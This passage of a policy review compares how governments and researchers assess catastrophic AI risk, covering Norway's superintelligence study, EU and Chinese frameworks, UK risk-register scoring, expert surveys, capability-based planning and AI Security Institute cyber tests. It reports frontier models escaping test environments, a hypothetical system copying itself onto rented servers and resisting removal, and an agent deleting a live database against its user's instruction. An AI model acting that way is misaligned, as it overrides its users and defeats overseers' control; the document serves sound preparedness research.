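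Organising the scenarios around ownership also means that a company, a state or a global body stays at least nominally in charge in three of them. In the remaining one, much of the harm comes from people using AI against each other. The Board and NIM mention human extinction when summarising what others believe, but none of their own scenarios ends in it. Their general chapter on rights has headings for democracy and the rule of law, social and economic rights, dignity and non-discrimination, and freedom of expression, but none for the right to life, the right that the gravest warnings about superintelligence concern.

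Some of the background research is thin. The Board and NIM cite Wikipedia for the idea of a technological singularity. They credit one open letter from 2023 with both requesting a six-month pause and calling extinction risk a global priority, but the second claim comes from a separate statement that the Center for AI Safety published two months later. They give Elon Musk's planned Grok 5 model about six million parameters, although leading models have had billions since 2019. Their evidence on progress also dated quickly. The newest model in their account of METR's measurements could handle tasks that take humans about an hour, and by February 2026 the figure was 12 hours. The legal analysis, which is the most original part of the study, does not depend on any of these details.

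The study passes all four tests. It is strongest on how harm would come about. On readiness, it mainly covers the law, and its bleak finding is that the legal protections rest on the assumption that the state can control the technology.

#### The official response

According to EPTA, the Norwegian Board of Technology explores the effects of technology, stimulates debate and advises parliament and other public bodies, which are not obliged to reply. Its *Tech Trends for the Norwegian Parliament 2025* (2025) had already warned that AGI might be just a few years away.

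Eleven months after the study came out, on 13 November 2026, the digitalisation ministry named an eight-member panel to advise on which AI risks need action now. It is led by Olav Lysne, a professor at OsloMet university. *Norway Weighs AI Threats* (Teige, 2026) reports that the panel's recommendations are due by 1 March 2027 and that the government plans a new national AI strategy. According to *Biovåpen og løpsk KI under lupen* (Jørgenrud, 2026), the government is taking even the most extreme scenarios seriously, from biological weapons to technology that gets completely out of control.

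That overlaps with the Board's subject, but it does not make the panel a reply to the study. By November 2026 ministers had many other reasons for concern, including incidents in which frontier models had escaped their test environments and entered real computer systems. Still, a ministry will find it more awkward to ignore advice it requested than unsolicited advice.

The Board has also been working on a separate AGI project. The Norwegian Board of Technology's *Scenarios for Artificial General Intelligence* sets out a plan to hold workshops with citizens as well as experts and to look at research, health care, public administration and national security. EPTA's *Scenarios for Artificial General Intelligence* lists the project as running from May 2025 to October 2026. The project complements the superintelligence study, which focuses on systems that surpass people and has little on the years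 before that, when AI only equals them.

### The European Union and AGI

Several EU bodies have the expertise to write something similar. The European Commission has an in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, and publishes regular strategic foresight reports. The European Parliament has a research service and the STOA panel. But the EU's most striking statements on AGI have come from the Commission's political leadership, usually in documents on other subjects.

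In a 2025 speech on the EU budget, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050" but that the Commission now expected this "already next year". In its AI Continent Action Plan, an industrial strategy, the Commission anticipates that the next generation of frontier models could bring a leap towards AGI that matches human capabilities. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025) quotes both statements as signs that the idea of early AGI is gaining acceptance in government.

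Neither one is an assessment. Both are public, concern the future and have stronger official backing than the Norwegian study, but a date in a budget speech is a general remark, with no account of what might go wrong or how bad it would be. The gap is odd, because a government that really expected machines to approach human reasoning within a year would urgently need to know what would happen next.

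The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which represents employers, unions and other civil society groups in Brussels, has used scenarios to think about AI at work. Its *Budúcnosť umelej inteligencie vo svete práce a na pracovisku* (2024), the Slovak version of a paper on the future of AI in the workplace, builds scenarios for 2035 from two uncertainties, geopolitical tension and public acceptance of AI. In the most favourable scenario, "AI for all", shared problems such as the climate crisis lead countries to cooperate and adopt common rules. The scenarios do not vary how capable AI becomes or whether people can control it, so the paper does not count as an assessment of catastrophic AI risk.

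#### The RAND Europe paper

The paper by Negele and colleagues is much closer to what a government would need, but it comes from RAND Europe, a research institute, and the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, rather than from an EU institution. The team reviewed about 300 English-language sources between July and November 2025 and defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds humans at "most economically useful cognitive work".

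To estimate when AGI might arrive, they first gathered existing forecasts from expert surveys, forecasting platforms and quantitative models. They then checked whether limits on computing power, data or algorithms seemed likely to stop progress. From this, they estimated a plausible window of 2030 to 2040, or possibly earlier. The window is wide, but it is more than the Norwegian study offers, and the check on bottlenecks makes it less dependent on intuition.

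Negele and colleagues judged Europe's readiness by how well its public institutions can follow frontier AI, how strong it is in the AI industry, and how sound its policies are. Europe did badly on all three. Its AI companies were 6 to 12 months behind the leaders, and it hosted only 5% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. They think Europe could end up having to choose between deep dependence on foreign AI and economic and strategic decline.

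Negele and colleagues fear that European states will be too weak to have much influence, whereas the Norwegian Board and NIM fear that superintelligence will give the state too much power over its citizens. Both could be right about the same country, because a government could be powerless in dealings with a foreign AI company and still use that company's product to gain overwhelming power over its own citizens.

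A weakness of the RAND paper is that most of its discussion of readiness concerns Europe's position in the market: models, data, computing power, capital, energy, talent and adoption. Europe could catch up on all seven and be no safer from a system that escapes human control. It might even be less safe, since another serious competitor could speed up the race. Negele and colleagues do discuss power passing to AI systems, and they want Europe to work for international stability, but a hurried reader could easily conclude that Europe mainly needs more data centres.

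Their main recommendation is that the Commission president should order an AGI Preparedness Report, modelled on the 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank. After several months of reading what governments and researchers had published, they still thought the EU needed such a study. The report would cover how Europe can benefit from AGI while remaining sovereign, how its institutions can prepare for rapid change, and how it can help keep the world stable.

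The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* already provides scenarios for such a report. It describes five futures that range from a new AI winter, in which progress and funding dry up, to an intelligence explosion. Like the British scenarios, they are meant for testing policies. The Commission could use them now, but until it does, they have only the authority of a think tank.

### China's state-linked assessments

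It is particularly important to check who wrote a Chinese document, because ministries, standards committees, state-backed institutes and companies all publish on AI safety, and foreign readers tend to attribute everything to "China". *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), an academic paper, describes most of the main documents up to late 2025. A more recent document is the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, published in November 2026.

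| Document | Who wrote it | Official standing | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Governance Framework (2024, updated 2025 and 2026) | TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee; the national computer emergency team co-published the first two editions | Official guidance, not binding | Weapons proliferation and loss of human control, among many other risks |
| National Emergency Response Plan (2025) | Central government | Official national plan | "AI security" incidents, on a list with earthquakes and infectious diseases |
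| Report on AI security (2025) | CAICT, a government-affiliated research institute | Research | Tests of 15 code-writing models, two of which it rated high risk |
| Frontier AI Risk Management Framework (2025) | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise | Voluntary template for developers | Thresholds for cyberattack, biological threats and loss of control |
| *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) | Researchers at Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | Represents no country, according to its own disclaimer | Five kinds of risk, including loss of control of superintelligence |

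The TC260 framework has the best claim to be an official assessment. TC260 belongs to China's standards administration, and its 2025 edition added "prevent loss of control" to the principles of AI governance. The framework is public, concerns future harms and names the right subject, so it passes all four tests, but it is a thin assessment. It is mainly meant to guide regulators and companies. The grading system that Zhang and colleagues describe sorts risks by where people use an AI system, at what scale and how intelligent it is. Those grades would help an official decide which products need closer inspection, but would not show how likely China is to face a loss of control or whether the country could cope. The 2026 edition adds a separate scheme for managing the risks of AI agents.

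The National Emergency Response Plan, which is more official still, puts AI security on a list of areas needing "mass monitoring and prevention". Zhang and colleagues infer that the Chinese authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risks. The inference is plausible but goes a little further than the evidence. "AI security" could mean a rogue system or leaked data and hacked chatbots, and data security is on the same list. Zhang and colleagues also observe that China's existing measures mostly target harmful content and security problems. They set a low threshold for catastrophe, at dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, whereas Chin's was several million deaths. A plan adequate for the smaller disaster might be useless in the larger one.

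The Shanghai framework is more specific about danger than the official documents. Its "yellow lines" are early warnings that call for extra safeguards, and its "red lines" can trigger limits on further development or release. A model crosses one of the red lines for biology if it makes harmful biological agents easier to obtain and spread, and the framework names the tests developers should use to check for this. But the framework is a voluntary template for companies, and no regulator has to enforce it.

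#### The World Internet Conference report

The World Internet Conference's report contains the frankest passage on superintelligence among these documents, but has the weakest official standing. The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing that grew out of an annual event organised by the Chinese authorities. Qiao Qian of Renmin University, Zeng Yi of the Beijing institute and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the report. Contributors came from Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Chinese state bodies and several foreign organisations.

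They write that humanity "currently lacks rigorous scientific guarantees" that superintelligence will remain controllable, and that losing control of it could be catastrophic or even threaten human existence. They want research and development that could lead to superintelligence to proceed cautiously until someone shows that it can be safe. They add that developers could create it unintentionally, because a self-improving system may quickly exceed the expected level of capability.

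The World Internet Conference report also ranks risks qualitatively, by how urgent they are and how far-reaching and reversible the harm would be. Fraud and deepfakes call for a fast response because they happen constantly and spread quickly, while slow changes to jobs and education call for long-term monitoring. For severe and irreversible harm, it recommends safeguards before release: tests for dangerous abilities, thresholds set in advance, and ways for people to take over or shut a system down. It says that the likelihood of catastrophe remains uncertain and that the evidence for it comes mainly from model tests and expert judgement.

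The report excludes military uses of AI, so it does not cover war between rival superintelligences, which worried both the Canadian workshop and the Norwegian Board. Because of the disclaimer, a foreign diplomat could not quote the passage on superintelligence to a Chinese counterpart as China's position. The report does show that researchers at prominent Chinese institutions can say these things in public, in English, under the name of an organisation with close links to the state.

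### Observatories

The World Internet Conference report takes its figures on past harm from the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which collects media reports and sorts them automatically. The monitor recorded about 2,700 incidents and hazards in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025, and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026. The monthly average rose from about 225 to 380 and then to at least 575.

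The monitor can find an incident only after a journalist has written about it, so the count goes up when newspapers cover AI more, even if nothing else changes. The count also gives every incident the same weight, so the release of a pathogen would add one to the total, just as a deepfake of a politician does. Because the monitor records past events, it fails the test of outlook. Its value for an assessment is in the small cases it preserves, such as an AI agent that deleted a company's live database in July 2025 after the user had asked it to pause code changes.

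The OECD also keeps an inventory of government policies on AI from more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations. Governments supply much of it themselves. For example, a Norwegian contact point added the entry *Norwegian Biotechnology Advisory Board* (OECD, 2025), about a board that studies the ethics of biotechnology, and an OECD analyst updated it the same day. The inventory's breadth makes it a good place to start looking for government assessments of superintelligence, but the number of entries under a country's name is little indication of whether that country has made one.

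Independent observatories can concentrate on the extreme risks that intergovernmental bodies tend to treat as one topic among many. The Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales works in Spanish on global catastrophic risks, including AI, and tries to interest governments in Spain and Latin America in managing them. Translating and adapting the technical literature for those governments is valuable because most of it is in English, and officials in small ministries are unlikely to have time to study material such as METR's measurements in detail. But the observatory does not represent a state, so its publications do not count as government assessments.

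The World Internet Conference report also scores 24 countries on 22 indicators of readiness for frontier AI risks, using public information up to the end of August 2026. Individual governments rarely attempt such comparisons. Most countries did relatively well on setting up institutions and worse on testing AI and verifying companies' claims. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The method rewards publicly documented measures, so a country with a capable but secretive security service would score badly. The finding on incident reporting is more robust, because a reporting system is not much use if the people who are supposed to report cannot find it.

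### What distance from government costs

The main trade-off for the freedom to publish is limited access. None of these documents draws on private testing of leading companies' unreleased models. The Norwegian study used published benchmarks and news stories, Negele and colleagues used literature up to November 2025, and the World Internet Conference document used public evaluations. If a company had built a much stronger system and kept it to itself, none of these documents would have accounted for it.

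Some conclusions do not require access to AI models. The Board and NIM could work out without it that Norwegian courts would have no power over a superintelligence in a foreign data centre, and their argument would be just as good if AI progress stopped for five years. But conclusions about timing or present danger depend on what the best systems can do now. METR warns that its own estimates become highly uncertain for tasks longer than 16 hours, and a public body working from public data will be least sure about the most capable systems.

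They also lack secret intelligence. The Norwegian story about global control depends on American and Chinese agencies discovering that two superintelligences are in contact. If that happened, the Board would presumably learn of it from press reports, perhaps years later. Outsiders also cannot easily find out whether a rival state has a secret AI project. Giving a few staff security clearance would help, but it would subject the Board to the publishing restrictions it avoids by being outside the ministry.

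The easiest shortcoming to fix is that nobody has to respond to the Norwegian Board of Technology's reports. In Britain, the government normally replies to a parliamentary select committee's report within two months, even if only to reject its recommendations. Norway's parliament could ask ministers to do the same for the Board. The reply could state which of the four scenarios the government considers worth planning for, and which ministry is responsible for that planning, without accepting that superintelligence is coming by 2030.

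## National risk registers and expert estimates of probability

The British and Norwegian scenario studies describe how people could lose control of AI, but neither estimates how likely that is. Governments give such estimates for other emergencies in their national risk registers, including for some that have never happened. Britain's register is the most useful to examine because officials publish the scales they use, and because Australian researchers have applied its method to estimate the chance of losing control of an AI system.

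### How British officials score an emergency

Each risk belongs to a lead department, according to the UK Government's (2026) progress report on national resilience. The department writes the reasonable worst-case scenario and scores it, and a panel of experts under an independent chair then challenges the result. For river flooding, for example, officials assume two weeks of flooding in a large urban area, with electricity and telecommunications out for several weeks. For a pandemic, they assume that half the population falls ill. Each likelihood score applies to the specific scenario, not to floods or diseases in general.

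Likelihood means the chance that the scenario happens at least once within five years for accidents and natural hazards, or within two years for attacks. The period for attacks is shorter because hostile groups can change their plans quickly. Departments estimate the chance of an accident or natural hazard from data, models and expert analysis. For attacks, they weigh the attackers' intentions and capabilities and how vulnerable the targets are.

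To score impact, officials rate the harm from 0 to 5 on each of seven dimensions, such as human welfare, essential services and the economy, and combine the ratings into one score. The UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2025) gives these bands:

| Score | Likelihood within the period | Deaths (impact) | Economic cost (impact) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
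| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Above 25% | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions |

Likelihood and impact are separate scores, so a risk can score 5 for impact and 1 for likelihood. Each step up the likelihood scale represents a roughly fivefold increase in likelihood. Departments also say how confident they are in each score, and the register shows the uncertainty as lines extending from a dot on a chart.

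The impact scale has no bands above 1,000 deaths, so a disaster that killed 1,001 people would get the same score for deaths as one that killed everybody in Britain. This rarely matters for floods or train crashes, but most of the worry about superintelligence concerns much larger death tolls, which the scale does not distinguish.

### Where AI appears in the British documents

The 2025 register covers 89 risks, but not loss of control of AI. The 2026 edition has 95, counting eight linked scenarios. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes several new entries, including disruption to data infrastructure and interference in democracy, but none on loss of control. It mentions AI mainly as something that makes other emergencies worse, for example by making cyber-attacks faster and easier to launch.

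UK officials still class AI itself as a chronic risk, like climate change and antimicrobial resistance. They assess such risks in a separate document, the government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025. It covers 26 long-term problems and gives no probabilities, because officials think probability estimates work less well for problems that are spread across society and last for years. Instead, they gathered evidence, held workshops on possible futures and mapped how the risks affect one another.

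The four-page AI entry concentrates on frontier AI. It covers biased decisions, disinformation, fraud, child abuse material, job losses and cyber-attacks, and a diagram includes the possibility that frontier AI might help someone design a biological weapon. The entry lists unemployment and an arms race between countries as longer-term uncertainties. Officials note that AI could advance faster than safety measures, but do not discuss people losing control of AI.

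In his answer to Parliament in February 2026, Jarvis said that the science department keeps its own AI risk register, which includes loss-of-control scenarios. He did not say how likely or how damaging the department thinks they are.

The chronic label suits a future in which people gradually hand over decisions until they have little influence left. But an AI system that quickly copies itself onto rented servers and resists removal would be an acute risk, which the government defines as a discrete event that requires an emergency response. Officials already divide other subjects this way, with climate change in the chronic analysis and floods and heatwaves in the register. AI could also have an entry in each document.

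### Registers in other countries

China's National Emergency Response Plan lists "AI security" among the risks to monitor, so it comes closer than the British register to treating AI as an acute emergency. But the list gives no likelihood scores, and "AI security" does not necessarily mean loss of control.

The United States has 15 National Planning Scenarios from the mid-2000s. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that 12 of them concerned terrorism, and that the list still influenced American emergency planning long after the threats had changed. None of the scenarios involves advanced AI, although the RAND Corporation has since assessed AI in a separate study of global catastrophic risks.

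Australia has no national risk assessment, according to *AI's national-security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), an article in The Strategist, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's commentary site. An Australian official who wants to compare AI with bushfires or pandemics therefore has to use another country's scale.

The OECD's comparison of twenty countries' assessments is no help in finding out which others now list advanced AI, because it dates from 2017.

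### The Australian estimate

The article in The Strategist cites an estimate of a 10–20% chance of losing control of an AI system within five years. The estimate comes from the AI Legislation Stress Test, a survey of 64 experts in AI and public policy. The advocacy group Australians for AI Safety announced the survey in *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025).

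The researchers applied the British method to five threats. They defined loss of control as AI companies losing control of a model because it copies itself, improves itself or gets around the measures containing it. Experts then estimated how likely each threat was to cause at least "moderate" harm (more than nine deaths or more than $20 million in costs) within five years, and how severe the harm would be if it happened.

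The 10–20% probability therefore covers events that fall short of a catastrophe, such as an escaped model doing $25 million of damage to a few companies before engineers delete it. The definition is also broader than the usual meaning of loss of control, because it includes cases where people can regain control. The 2026 incidents in which frontier models escaped their test environments arguably met the first half of the definition, but whether they would have counted depends on how much damage they did.

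The range probably does not show how much the experts disagreed, either. The article gives a 40–50% chance that AI will cause moderate harm by providing access to dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to make biological weapons. Both ranges match standard probability bands used by British intelligence analysts, which suggests that they are answer categories. If 30 experts had said 1% and the other 34 had said 40%, that disagreement would have been more informative than any single band.

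Verbal descriptions of probability add to the confusion. The article calls 10–20% "far from a remote chance", while the British register uses "highly unlikely" for probabilities from 5% to 25%. British government experts also used "highly unlikely" in 2023 to describe an existential threat from AI. They did not say whether they were using the official scale, but if they were, their statement was much less reassuring than it sounded.

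The experts agreed more about readiness, and between 78% and 93% of them, depending on the threat, thought the government's measures were inadequate. An expert can be confident of that without knowing how likely the threat is, because it depends mostly on existing laws and institutions.

### The survey of 272 experts

A larger survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, came out in June 2026. Researchers at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland questioned 272 people from universities, industry, government and civil society in 37 countries. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer, see anonymous feedback from the rest of the group, and then answer again.

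The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists 24 categories of AI risk, from discrimination to weapons. For each category, experts divided their probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this for two futures, one in which governments and companies carry on as they are and one in which they make reasonable, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

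The experts gave 18 of the 24 categories at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if nothing changes. With the extra efforts, five categories still met that threshold. TechTarget lists these as dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. The list does not name loss of control, although a model with dangerous capabilities would be harder to bring back under control.

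"Catastrophic" here meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. These thresholds are equally bad only if a human life is worth $100,000, far less than the values governments use when deciding whether to fund road safety improvements. A single severe hurricane can cost $100 billion. An expert who put the chance of catastrophe from unemployment at 10% may have been thinking of an expensive recession in which AI killed nobody, so that figure cannot be read as a 10% chance of mass death.

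The 18 estimates are also hard to combine. If each category had a 10% chance of a catastrophe within five years and all were independent, the chance of at least one by 2031 would be about 85% (1 − 0.9^18). Few of the experts would probably endorse that figure if asked directly. The categories overlap, since one cyber-attack could count under several of them, so the implied total is lower. If they overlapped completely, it would be 10%. The survey is therefore a better guide to which risks experts rank highest than to the total danger.

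Both surveys are subject to selection effects. The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) describes the panel as "international AI risk experts", and people who think AI is fairly safe are less likely to spend their careers studying its risks. Volcanologists are self-selected in a similar way, but they can check their opinions against actual eruptions, while AI risk experts have no comparable record of catastrophes.

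### Putting loss of control on the British scale

If a British official used the Australian estimate to add loss of control to the register as an accident at an AI company, the assessment period would be five years, the same as in the survey. The estimated chance of 10–20% falls within the 5–25% band, so the likelihood score would be 4.

The impact score is harder to choose. The survey's threshold of nine deaths or $20 million could mean a score as low as 2, but the article in The Strategist compares loss of control with pandemics in both likelihood and consequences, which implies a 5. The table shows the neighbouring emergencies for three impact scores, first using the Australian estimate and then using a tenth of that estimate.

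| Assumed impact | At 10–20% (likelihood 4) | At 1–2% (likelihood 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 5, catastrophic | A pandemic; a major failure of the water supply | Below a pandemic, but no lower than a national power outage |
| 4, significant | Severe space weather; extreme cold; an outbreak of an emerging infectious disease | Major flooding; a heatwave; a failure of the gas supply |
| 2, limited | A small chemical or biological attack; the collapse of a major social care provider | A serious accident involving dangerous goods |

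The article in The Strategist would put loss of control in the top left cell. That placement requires a 5–25% chance of the catastrophic scenario itself, but the experts estimated the chance of moderate harm or worse. If half of the incidents causing at least moderate harm were catastrophic, the chance of catastrophe would be 5–10%, and the entry would stay beside pandemics. If only one in ten were, the chance would be 1–2%, as in the right-hand column. Someone who accepts the Australian figure in full could therefore still arrive at the lower estimate.

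The bands are so wide that a tenfold cut in the probability, to 1–2%, moves the entry by only one column. A catastrophic loss of control would still rank with emergencies that Britain spends a lot of money preparing for. The estimate would have to be about a hundred times lower, at 0.1–0.2%, to reach the bottom band, and even that band has entries, such as an accident involving a large passenger ship. A low probability is therefore a poor reason for leaving loss of control out. Mengesha and colleagues report that the classified assessment behind the register has a minimum likelihood of one in 100,000 years, but a 1% chance over five years is about one in 500 per year, or 200 times that minimum.

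The choice of impact score makes more difference. Raising it from 2 to 5 moves the risk from the level of a failed care company to that of Covid-19. If officials treated loss of control as a malicious risk, perhaps because someone had released the system on purpose, they would also have to estimate its likelihood over two years instead of five. A steady risk of 10–20% over five years is about 4–9% over two, a range that spans two likelihood bands. The risk is unlikely to be steady while AI is improving quickly, so the chance in the first two years would probably be lower.

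### Opinion without a track record

These estimates can be criticised as only opinions, because nobody has a record of forecasts and outcomes for loss of control. After a few hundred forecasts of a 20% chance of rain, by contrast, anyone can check whether it rained on about a fifth of those days. Mengesha and colleagues add that experts' forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive differ by orders of magnitude. If one expert put the chance of losing control at 0.3% and another put it at 30%, their estimates would score 2 and 5 respectively on the register's likelihood scale.

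Putting such a number on an official chart could also mislead readers, who would see its dot next to the one for floods and assume that officials had similar evidence for both. A minister might then move money from a flood barrier, whose benefits engineers can calculate, to a programme justified by a survey of 64 people.

The UK register already includes likelihood estimates that cannot be made by counting past cases alone. It scores the likelihood of a nuclear miscalculation between countries other than Britain and its allies, although no country has ever started a nuclear war by mistake. Its scores for attacks depend on judgements about what hostile people intend. Officials put the chance of "disease X", a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, at 5–25%. Past pandemics give them some idea of how often new ones arrive, but there are no past cases of disease X itself.

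This reply answers the objection that a register should contain only risks with good statistics, because that rule would remove many entries from the British register. It is less convincing as a defence of the 10–20% figure. Intelligence analysts who estimate the chance of an attack often know something about the people who might carry it out, and they can learn from the many smaller plots that do happen. Historians have documented several near misses with nuclear weapons. There is less evidence on AI, though the escapes of 2026 have started to provide near misses there too.

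A reasonable compromise would be to list loss of control with a wide range and a low confidence rating, which the register's method already allows. This would show readers that officials take the risk seriously but do not know how large it is. If officials omit the entry, they still have to decide how much to spend on preparing, but without a published estimate nobody outside government can challenge the assumption behind that decision.

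A government can rank a risk correctly and still prepare for it poorly. Pandemic influenza topped the British register from 2008 to 2020, so officials had identified roughly the right danger, but their preparations did not allow for people spreading a disease without symptoms, as happened with Covid-19. Mengesha and colleagues use this case to argue that governments should spend less effort predicting emergencies and more checking how they could respond.

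### Planning by capability

Capability-based planning starts from what a government would need to be able to do. Suppose an unreleased AI model copies itself onto rented cloud servers. Without knowing how likely that is, officials can ask who would notice, which department would take charge, and whether anyone has the legal power to make the cloud company shut the servers down. If nobody does, the officials have found a gap they can fix. American defence planners and Dutch flood engineers already plan for uncertain futures in similar ways.

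Mengesha and colleagues set out a three-step procedure for AI, which begins with collecting scenarios in four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyber-attacks. To avoid choosing only the scenarios that come to mind most easily, they vary three yes-or-no features within each class. For loss of control, the features are whether few or many actors have the technology, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has already begun improving itself. They then look for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations.

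Next, raters assess government capabilities against every scenario. A capability pairs an action with a target, such as containing a model or cutting off computing power. Raters decide whether it would be relevant, whether a competent government could use it in time without preparing first, and whether anything else could replace it. They then score how much it would help and how much it would harm others. For example, shutting down a large data centre might stop a rogue system but also take hospitals offline.

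Finally, the government chooses a rule for setting priorities. It might favor capabilities that help in many scenarios and rarely backfire, or prepare only for the worst cases. The same ratings work for any rule, so ministers who disagree about how much risk to accept can use the same table.

#### What the pilot found

The team tested this on 13 of the 65 capabilities on its list. All but one would need preparation before a crisis. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 at once. A government with half of them might be little better off than one with none, because a single gap could let the AI system escape. Responding to a biological attack required far fewer capabilities, and health services and emergency planners already had some of those.

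Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, both forms of coordination, ranked highest under most of the rules. A government can do some of this at little cost, for example by naming a lead department for each type of AI crisis. But the order changed when the team counted only capabilities that would decide the outcome. Containing AI systems already in use then met the test in 32% of scenarios, more than any other capability, while mobilising institutions met it in 4%. A government that followed only the advice on coordination could be well organised but have no means of stopping the system. Britain may be close to that position. Whittaker reports in *Preparing for AI Emergencies* that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, found in 2025 that the government lacked the powers it would need to intervene in an AI crisis.

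These results are very preliminary, and Mengesha and colleagues describe their figures as illustrations of the method. They did the rating themselves, and no capability had more than two ratings. A full table of 65 capabilities and 28 scenarios would have 1,820 cells, each needing several expert judgements. Many of those judgements would be guesses, since no government has ever tried to contain a rogue AI system.

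#### Where probability comes back in

Planning by capability still involves probability. Seven of the 28 scenarios threaten human existence, so counting every scenario equally gives those seven a quarter of the total weight. Someone who thinks they are extremely unlikely would want to give them less weight, and would need a probability to decide how much less. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of scenarios acts as a hidden weighting.

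A finance ministry also cannot use the method to decide how much to spend on AI emergencies compared with floods. A register can help with that, if only roughly, because it puts both on the same scale. Once the ministry has set a budget, the capability table is much better for deciding what to buy. A government that had to start with one would probably learn more from the table, since officials can establish this year whether a legal power is missing, whereas the probability of losing control may stay in dispute until it is too late to prepare.

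The table shows only what a government would need. Finding out what a particular country already has takes a separate audit. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) tried a version of one on Australia in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*. They looked for public data on how exposed the country is to AI-related harm, how well it could respond, and how well it is adapting for the longer term. They found room for improvement in medical stockpiles and screening orders for dangerous biological and chemical materials. But they had no agreed standard for how prepared a country should be, much of their data only ranked Australia against other countries, and they covered only cyber, chemical and biological risks.

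Britain audits its ability to respond to emergencies in general. In 2026 the Cabinet Office assessed all 23 of the country's national response capabilities and, for the first time, had a team look for weaknesses in the results. Mengesha and colleagues think this audit is currently the only way Britain could prepare for a sudden AI emergency, because the national risk register treats AI as a chronic risk. No department is responsible for working out which capabilities such an emergency would require.

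## What state testing institutes have found and published

To compare the risks of AI with those of floods and pandemics, officials need evidence of what AI systems can do. State testing institutes produce some of this evidence by testing models, sometimes before their public release. The UK's AISI grew out of a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Sunak recalls that the pace of development surprised even the company heads.

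AISI's work covers loss of control as well as misuse. In *Letter AI Security Institute*, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in 2025, told Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" and that nobody yet knew the full extent of those risks.

### From a test result to a national risk

Testers start by giving a model a task and recording whether it succeeds. For hacking, they often use a cyber range, a mock computer network that a model can attack without harming anyone. In simpler exercises, they plant a weakness for the model to find. The AI Security Institute's hardest range, Zero Energy, imitates a company network that has passed a security design review and has no planted weakness, according to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 tests on it, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes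 All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol completed none.

AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so these results measure what the models can do, and a member of the public would find it harder to get the same help. Twelve tests is also a small sample. If they were independent attempts at the same task, a model with a 78% success rate would still pass all twelve about 5% of the time.

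Success in a test proves more than failure does. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a completed task establishes a lower bound on a model's abilities. GPT-5.6 Sol's zero might mean that it cannot break into such a network, or that it would have succeeded with better tools or instructions. The perfect score has a drawback too, because AISI can no longer use Zero Energy to measure how much better the next model is.

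AISI also tracks, across successive models, the length of cyber tasks that models complete on their own, measured by the time a human expert would need. Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, reports that this length was doubling every eight months, but that by February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months. The strongest models released since then have improved faster still, according to the same article. techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* gives the new doubling time as four months.

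The two figures may be the same estimate rounded differently, but the rounding matters a lot. If models can complete one-hour tasks now, then in two years they would complete eight-hour tasks with a doubling time of eight months, 28-hour tasks with five months and 64-hour tasks with four months. A few recent models can also change the estimate a great deal, because a faster trend that began a few months ago has only a few data points.

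AISI's measurements end with the newest model it has tested, so anyone who extends the trend into 2027 is judging that whatever drove the progress will continue. Summaries can also make a result sound broader than it is. In its summary, techUK wrote that "frontier model capabilities" are doubling, although the measurement concerns hacking.

Drawing conclusions about national risk from a model's test results requires assumptions about who will have such models and what they will do with them. In April 2026 AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and found it significantly better than earlier models at multi-step cyberattacks. Wiggin's *Government publishes open letter to businesses* recounts that ministers then wrote to business leaders that AISI had found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any previous model. That claim follows from the tests, but the warning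 that businesses face growing danger also assumes that attackers will get a similar model, and Anthropic had held Mythos back from general release.

The AI Security Institute compared open-weight and closed models on cyber tasks. It found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the current gap holds, criminals could download a model that hacks as well as GPT-6 Astra in the first half of 2027, and no company could restore its safeguards once they were removed. No such model exists yet to test, so this forecast is a fairly short extrapolation from two measured quantities.

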